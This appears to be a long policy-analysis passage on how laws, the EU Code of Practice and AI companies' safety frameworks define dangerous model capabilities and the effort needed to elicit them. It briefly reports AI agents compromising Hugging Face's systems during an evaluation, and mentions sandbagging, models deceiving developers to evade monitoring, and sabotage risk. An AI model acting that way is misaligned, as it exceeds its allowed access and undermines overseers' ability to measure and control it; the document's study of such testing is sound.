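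Each line also has a different problem when applied to the three models. The fixed line covers Kestrel and Plover and excludes Gannet, but if efficiency improved tenfold a year, training from scratch would require only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about six months. The relative line gives the same result today. But if Gannet's developer had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on weather forecasting, a third of that would be enough to train the prohibited ability from scratch, and Gannet would be covered because its developer had used more compute on something irrelevant.

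Read literally, SB 1047's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A $1,000 fine-tune, the most likely way to bring out a hidden ability, fell outside the definition unless someone had also combined the copy with other software.

### Compute as an observable proxy

A supporter of the merely possible standard might welcome its collapse into a test of training compute, because officials can at least apply such a test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute is essential to training, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that others can verify it afterwards. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Measuring compute requires no elicitation, so sandbagging can't affect the result. These advantages explain why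 the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk based on compute and why some treaty proposals would cap compute.

A legislature that wants a compute threshold should write one explicitly. If it instead prohibits any model that "could possibly" do something, courts will hear years of expert evidence about abilities when the only fact that matters is the size of the model. The European Commission openly uses compute as a stand-in, calling it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

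The proxy gets worse as training becomes more efficient. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, researchers trained a second model to pick the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem. With its help, a model with 6 billion weights outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The extra training used about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, though running the system took much more. A regulator watching for large training runs would have missed the improvement. The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues drew them from experiments by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that flattered their methods.

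Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, found a similar pattern when it made the same comparison for the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. On science and mathematics tests, the gain was roughly what ten times the original training compute would have produced, but the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to that compute. In the Claude models Epoch examined, about half of the gain came from longer thinking at the time of use, which a count of training compute excludes. The estimates are very uncertain, and about a tenth of the tests Epoch compared showed essentially no improvement.

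The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the overall gain in efficiency well above Epoch AI's central guess of tenfold a year. Even at tenfold, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in two years, below both the American and the European thresholds. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, including text from stronger models. It also cautions that some gains appear only at large scale, so small developers may not get all of them. Newer models don't always take more compute to train. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

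A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had crossed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold when the US government adopted it in 2023. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would exempt dangerous models that were trained more efficiently, while lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

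Small specialised models fall below almost any practical compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents.

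## What laws and official codes say about testing effort

Most of the laws below cover developers based on training compute, and few specify how much effort must go into eliciting a covered model's abilities. The European Union's Code of Practice does so in some detail. The American texts use words such as "easily", "reasonably" and "foreseeable", so whoever applies them has to decide how much effort is required.

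### "Easily modified" in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its abilities. The model had to have at least tens of billions of weights, be useful across many contexts, and be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

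"Exhibits" is close to the demonstrated standard, and "could be easily modified to exhibit" extends the definition to abilities nobody has yet seen. Because "easily" implies some limit on cost, the order's definition was much narrower than the merely possible standard. Kestrel, which needs about $50,000 of further training to do the prohibited task, would have had a fair chance of meeting the definition, but Gannet, the weather model, would not have.

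But "easily" doesn't specify who would be modifying the model. A $50,000 training run is routine for a machine-learning engineer at a large company and out of reach for most other people. The mention of non-experts doesn't settle this, because it describes who would benefit from the finished model. A single expert could modify the model and pass it on to thousands of non-experts.

It is also unclear what counts as "modified." In June, the hobbyist's scaffold brought Heron within the means of an ordinary team without changing the weights. If attaching a scaffold counts as modifying the model, Heron met the definition then. If only changing the weights counts, a regulator would have to argue that Heron already "exhibits" an ability no one has seen. It is equally unclear whether a larger token budget counts as a modification. A drafter who borrows this phrase should specify that modifications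 include changes to prompts, tools, outside software and computing time, as well as to the weights.

The order was much clearer about safeguards. A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical protections meant to stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability. Under that rule, AISI's Zero Energy runs would have been good evidence about the Astra models, even though the testers had switched the safeguards off.

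The order based companies' reporting duties on training compute rather than on any of this wording. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order used a second definition for those duties until the Commerce Department could write its own. Its compute threshold was 10²⁶, lowered to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

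### SB 1047 from draft to draft

The California Legislature's record of SB 1047 lists ten amendments between 20 March and 22 August 2024. Over that period, the bill moved from defining dangerous abilities towards measuring the size and cost of training.

The spring drafts defined "hazardous capability" to include an ability that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. The drafts thus specified a reference actor, but incompletely, because they set no limit on the experts' time or money. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by reasonably excluding such a capability. To do so before training, it had to predict what abilities unknown experts would later draw out of the model.

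A new Frontier Model Division might have made the task easier. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have issued standards for preventing unreasonable risks from models with hazardous capabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later proposed amendments to eliminate the exemption.

The bill's definition of a covered model also changed. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that they "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. This second criterion required a forecast, so the bill could have covered a model before anyone had tested it. The final version dropped that criterion and added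 the $100 million cost condition.

As training became more efficient, the May version would have covered models that used less compute, but as compute became cheaper, the final version would have stopped covering models that used a lot of it but cost less than $100 million. A drafter who wants a law to keep up with better methods should check whether each condition will widen or narrow the law's coverage over time.

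The final bill still required developers to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. "Reasonably capable" could mean that the model succeeds at the task fairly often, or that someone could get it to do the task with reasonable effort. A court could rule differently on the same model depending on which reading it chose.

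### The AI Act's recorded capabilities

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act classifies a general-purpose model with such capabilities as presenting systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider, the company that puts it on the market.

The definition applies "recorded", a word that suggests the demonstrated standard, only to the leading models used for comparison. It doesn't specify whether anyone must also have recorded the new model's abilities. A separate provision calls for evaluation with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including benchmarks, which suggests that somebody should measure them. However, the European Commission can also designate a model after considering factors such as its size, training data and number of users.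 Because of this power and the presumption based on 10²⁵ operations, the Act can cover a model that no one has tested.

Under-elicitation can distort this comparison in either direction. If testers elicit too little of a new model's capability, it may seem to fall short of the leading models when it doesn't. If they elicit too little from the leading models, the recorded level is too low and the definition covers more models than it should. Better elicitation of the leading models could then raise that level above an unchanged rival's, so that the definition no longer covers the rival, although the compute presumption might still apply to it.

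Comparing a model with others on the market, a standard that shifts as they improve, suits a law that aims extra duties at the most advanced companies. It would be a poor basis for a prohibition, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous after competitors overtake it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds that account for capabilities.

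### How hard the Code of Practice makes testers try

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the testing detail that the Act leaves out. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained".

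This wording is close to the reasonably elicitable standard. It doesn't require anyone to have seen the capability, and "likely" excludes feats that would take extraordinary luck or resources. On its own, "likely" would be as vague as "easily", because what is likely depends on who is trying. Appendix 3.2 of the Code addresses this by setting minimum levels of effort.

Testers must use techniques that are at least state of the art to minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The Code's examples include changing the computing time allowed per task, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and careful prompting. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. Testers must also do at least as well as two groups of people:

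- **Misuse actors.** Their elicitation must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the harm under study.
- **Expected users.** Their scaffolds and tools must match those in products planned for the model. They must also match those in known products built on similar models, unless the provider can rule out a similar use.

Which requirement is strictest depends on the harm. If the likely misuser is an amateur, a tester using state-of-the-art methods already does far more than the amateur could. If the misuser is a foreign intelligence service, matching it is the harder requirement, and a company may not be able to do so without the classified data that Goemans and colleagues mention. The provider also writes the risk scenarios, so it has some control over which misusers its testers must match. The Code gives figures describing the attackers a provider must be able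 to keep away from its model weights, but Appendix 3.2 gives none for elicitation.

The Code's recitals allow less advanced methods where these can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This exception makes sense for a model far less capable than the leading ones, but it will rarely apply to a highly capable model, because failed trials are not conclusive, however many there are.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams need. Depending on the risk and the method, they should have access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the results. Team members might have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, have designed a widely used evaluation, or have worked in the field for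 three years. Under the Code, giving teams at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Twenty business days is reasonable for running an existing test but may be far too short for building a new one. The period is supposed to include designing or adapting the evaluation, and AISI needed five months just to prepare Zero Energy. The Code adjusts the time to the novelty of the method, so a regulator could insist on more. Even so, people will be tempted to treat twenty days as a maximum, because it is one of the few figures in the appendix.

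Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. If a provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code also calls for large enough samples and reproducible results. It doesn't specify how many trials to run or what success rate they must rule out, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether five failures are enough to show that a model lacks a capability.

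The Code sets a standard for the developer's testing effort, so a developer can breach it even with a model that is below the threshold. Suppose the relevant misuser is the law's team of five engineers with $500,000. Heron's developer spent only $20,000 on testing before the March release, so it probably fell short of the Code. But spending the full $500,000 wouldn't have revealed the capability, because the cheapest way to bring it out at the time cost $2 million.

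### Whom the Code binds

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had announced it would not sign.

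A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the AI Act. It must evaluate its systemic-risk models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect its model weights, but it has to show compliance in some other way. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from non-signatories too. A dispute over testing effort could therefore involve Appendix 3 even if the developer never signed the Code.

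CSET says that signing the code gives a provider a "presumption of conformity". The Act uses that phrase for compliance with official European standards. Until those standards exist, it lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker protection. A provider in a dispute should therefore be careful about claiming that signing gives it a presumption of conformity.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

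Of the rules covered here, Europe's is the most detailed on how thoroughly to test, and the Commission can now penalise inadequate testing. But neither the Act nor the Code bans general-purpose models for having a particular capability. Providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET points out, although they must set measurable levels in advance. If a model's risks exceed those levels, the provider is supposed to reduce them before releasing it.

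Signatories must keep a detailed account of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and justify their choice of methods to the EU's AI Office if it asks. These records could be very important in a later dispute, because an investigator could see which scaffolds and budgets the testers used. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

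### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, doesn't specify how hard developers must test. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

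SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and how much effort to put into testing. The law doesn't specify whose skill and resources the tests should assume, and it sets no minimum standard for elicitation, so it doesn't settle whether a capability must be demonstrated, reasonably elicitable or merely possible to count. One company could count only what its testers have seen, while another could count whatever a skilled attacker might achieve.

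The developer must then comply with its own framework. A company that promises fine-tuning and 100 million tokens per attempt breaks the law if it skips either, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate testing." This gives careful lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, a milder form of the incentive not to look. The law also requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, which might counter this incentive. If a standards body published a good minimum for elicitation, this requirement would make it harder for developers to ignore.

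SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Disputes about elicitation are probably most likely to reach a California court this way. If a developer announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, and a university team got it to do so a month later, the court would have to ask whether the developer's tests gave it reasonable grounds for the statement. The court could answer that from what the developer knew and did, without deciding whether the model had the capability on the release date.

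SB 53 uses the word "elicit" in an exception to a reporting duty. Developers must report a critical safety incident when a model deceives them to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception spares developers from reporting every successful test as an emergency, but it also means that a deliberate demonstration of a dangerous ability isn't an incident. The developer would still have to summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments in the report it publishes when it releases the model.

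An earlier draft of the law would have provided more outside scrutiny. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it included annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. Under the enacted law, a large developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved.

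Future revisions of SB 53 seem unlikely to introduce a capability test. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of covered models and developers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria strongly favor a threshold based on training compute over one based on the effort needed to elicit a capability.

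### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) required a developer's safety protocol to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to test whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, running it with "increased computational resources", or combining it with other software.

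These correspond closely to fine-tuning, larger token budgets and scaffolds. A developer that tested its model only in the form customers received would have had an obvious gap in its protocol. Heron's developer, for example, would have needed a way to test how outside software might affect its model, even before the hobbyist wrote the scaffold.

The list set no limit on the amount of modification or computing, but the Act used it only to direct the testing. A ban on every model that someone could modify into a dangerous one would have become a test of size. Instead, the Act banned deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and if better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The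 Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower liability standard than California's.

Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. A court could then have compared the original scaffold and budget with those used to discover a capability later. But developers still decided how much testing to do. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a close reading of the bill, points out that a company could have published a protocol admitting that it ran no tests. The attorney general might then have sued over inadequate precautions.

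Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the original version would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

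The New York State Assembly's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original provisions with wording close to SB 53's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments remove the list of modifications, the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the duty to keep replicable test records. They leave the law less specific about testing effort. They also reduce the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

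New York gave a regulator more discretion than California did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and can consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could, for instance, try to make developers disclose their token budgets, numbers of attempts and use of fine-tuning. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies can update rules more easily than legislatures can amend statutes, which would help as elicitation methods improve. But a regulation generally can't override a statutory definition, so while the office could probably make developers disclose how thoroughly they had tested their models, it would struggle to turn "foreseeable and material risk" into a ban on particular abilities.

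### A classified federal benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). The order doesn't define that term, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached the level. Agencies had until 1 August to develop the process. Companies can then choose to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

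This threshold is a version of the demonstrated standard, because a benchmark score is a recorded result. It lacks that standard's usual predictability, because a developer can't look up the threshold or find out how hard the government's testers will try. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below the threshold. If the testers draw on the NSA's own expertise, they may also bring out abilities that few outside attackers could reach. This matters little when the consequence is a voluntary review. If the same threshold triggered a ban, a developer could fairly object that the law was defining capability by what an intelligence agency can elicit, without stating this in its text.

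The Congressional Research Service contrasts the voluntary scheme with the administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing of some models before release, and notes that some proposed bills would require it.

### The texts side by side

The last column gives the nearest of the three standards where there is one.

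| Text | Trigger words | Effort required | Reference actor | Who decides | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" | Not stated | None | Commerce Department, for reporting duties | Demonstrated, or elicitable at low cost |
| SB 1047, spring 2024 drafts (never law) | "hazardous capability" | Enough to exclude the ability reasonably | Outside experts, with no budget limit | Developer at first, under state oversight | Between reasonably elicitable and merely possible |
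| AI Act, Article 3(64) | Matches or exceeds capabilities "recorded" in leading models | Appropriate tools and benchmarks | None | European Commission | Demonstrated, plus a compute presumption |
| EU Code of Practice | "can likely be attained" | State of the art, with 20 business days as a guide | Relevant misuse actors and expected users | Provider, under Commission supervision | Reasonably elicitable |
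| SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Whatever the developer's framework promises | None | Developer | None |
| RAISE Act as passed (replaced) | "unreasonable risk" | Tests covering modification, added computing and other software, in unstated amounts | None | Developer, then a court if the attorney general sued | None, though testing had to cover elicitation |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | "foreseeable and material risk" | Whatever the developer's framework promises | None | Developer, subject to any state rules | None |
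| Executive Order 14409 | Reaches a classified cyber threshold | Not public | None stated | NSA director | Demonstrated |

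## What AI companies' safety policies say, and how they have been applied

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act let each large developer set its own thresholds and then hold it to the framework it publishes, so a court may have to interpret a company's own wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal compliance documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves definitions such as SB 53's to those documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach to severe risks. Whether a promise about testing can be enforced may depend on which document contains it.

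### Whose abilities the policies assume

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a "well-resourced team" could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic describes such a team as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities.

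The higher threshold compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is sensible because if each new model were compared with the previous one, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

These descriptions are more specific than anything in the American statutes, but they cover only the people who would use the model to make a weapon. Like Executive Order 14110's mention of non-experts, they leave out whoever elicits the capability from the model. A drafter should specify both who elicits the capability and who uses it.

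OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, is better on this point. Its tests are meant to approximate what the adversary in each threat model could get the AI to do. Testers use a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. On that view, Heron's failed tests in March would not have been conclusive, and the developer would have had to allow for a scaffold that nobody had written yet.

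The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction on actors with low to medium resources. Testers give the model scaffolds and other aids so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous levels so that it has warning before a model reaches them.

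Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* has testers prepare a model with the tools and scaffolds that a particular threat actor might use. Testers may also consider what the attack would cost and whether the actor could get the computing power, restricted materials or laboratory it needs. Meta comes closest of the four companies to treating capability as a question of cost, but none of the four companies' descriptions quantifies the elicitation itself in dollars, hours or tokens.

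### How hard the testers try

Anthropic's current policy gives little detail about testing. The company writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, ideally one that outside bodies could judge. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had more concrete instructions for testers, who were to use models without safety training and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. The current policy gives critics fewer specifics to check the company's testing against.

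Detailed rules don't guarantee good testing either. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required, because the company had no way to predict a buffer with confidence.

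The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, which it said gave its staff time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A regulator who sets a tight testing deadline could likewise get worse tests.

According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI plans to run frequent "Scalable Evaluations", which take little effort, and less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging among its research categories, separate from its three main categories of dangerous capability.

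### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored about 63%, with wide margins of error.

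The trial showed that the model helped a good deal with a plan on paper, but not that an amateur could carry the plan out. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, which it had ruled out for every earlier model. It added filters against requests for help with such weapons and tightened security against theft of the weights. It did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4. The ASL-3 protections began as a precaution pending further study, but version 3.4 commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving them.

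In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, the level below "Critical", although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

"Cannot rule out" is a rule about the burden of proof, not a fourth definition of capability. Normally a regulator would have to show that a model has a prohibited capability. Under this rule, the model counts as having the capability unless the developer shows otherwise. Under the "reasonably elicitable" standard, the developer would have to show that the elicitation cost C(T, M, t) is beyond the reference actor's means, with a chance of error no greater than α.

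This burden makes sense only with the reasonably elicitable standard. A developer could meet the burden under the demonstrated standard by pointing out that no test had recorded the capability. The developer of a large model could never meet it under the merely possible standard, because enough retraining would always produce the capability. The companies' policies don't specify α, so each decision depends on how much doubt the company will accept.

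### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed "AI R&D-4", its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. In the same statement, it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show the limits of what the models could do. The company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

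One problem with the survey is its small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said the model could not do the job, up to 17% of their colleagues might still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for failed trials. The survey also measured opinions, and although staff who use a model every day learn a lot about it, they do so mostly with the scaffolds they already have.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic maintained that the model had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That report covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. In May 2025, when Anthropic was similarly unsure whether a model had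 crossed a threshold, it had acted as if the model had.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

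Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times a year, and doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

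The threshold is met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" this doubling, and the word "expect" turned out to matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's position through its risk report, its filings for a planned share sale and the documentation for its newest model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Early indicators point to acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
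| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected models and overall progress |

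The last two entries are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. This threshold would be hard to use in a ban on models, because no amount of elicitation from Mythos 5.2 would reveal how fast Anthropic's research is going.

METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private report's own figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The burden of proof could easily decide such a case. A regulator that had to prove a factor of 2 would fall just short with 1.97, but Anthropic would almost certainly fail if it had to prove that the factor was below 2, since nobody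 can measure the speed of research to within 2%.

By November the evidence of acceleration was stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted version.

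Anthropic nevertheless based its determination on what it expected. There is a good argument for allowing that, because by the time tests show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

Outsiders can't check the forecast because, as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't specify the future models, the expected acceleration or when it will come. Anthropic had not announced what it would do differently and wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but the company won't commit to the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry unless competitors follow them too.

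A forecast is a reasonable basis for starting precautions early but a poor one for prohibiting an existing model. A developer's expectation that its next model will be able to break into networks does not give Heron, its current model, that ability.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI moved from doubt to a firm finding in 25 days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, which was still in development. It cited a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement but described no particular attack, so it concluded only that Astra performed well enough for Critical capability to be a real possibility.

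As a result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold at the time.

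This was only partly due to the "cannot rule out" finding. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents, while running a cybersecurity evaluation, had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident, which did not involve Astra, led to a two-week pause in some training.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and published much more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and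 gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't quite match the definition. The framework requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to infer the rest. The framework also requires the model to work "without human intervention". The September announcement describes it as working without a person guiding each step, and a defence lawyer could argue that this leaves room for some intervention.

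A model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The UK institute's network tests in December fit that wording better than anything OpenAI had published in September.

Neither finding led OpenAI to abandon the model. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August and prepared to release Astra with limited access to the most advanced cyber features. Under the framework, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as at release, and OpenAI judged that Astra had them. A legislature that copied the Critical definition into an outright ban would attach a much harsher consequence to it than OpenAI has.

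### How outside assessors rate the testing

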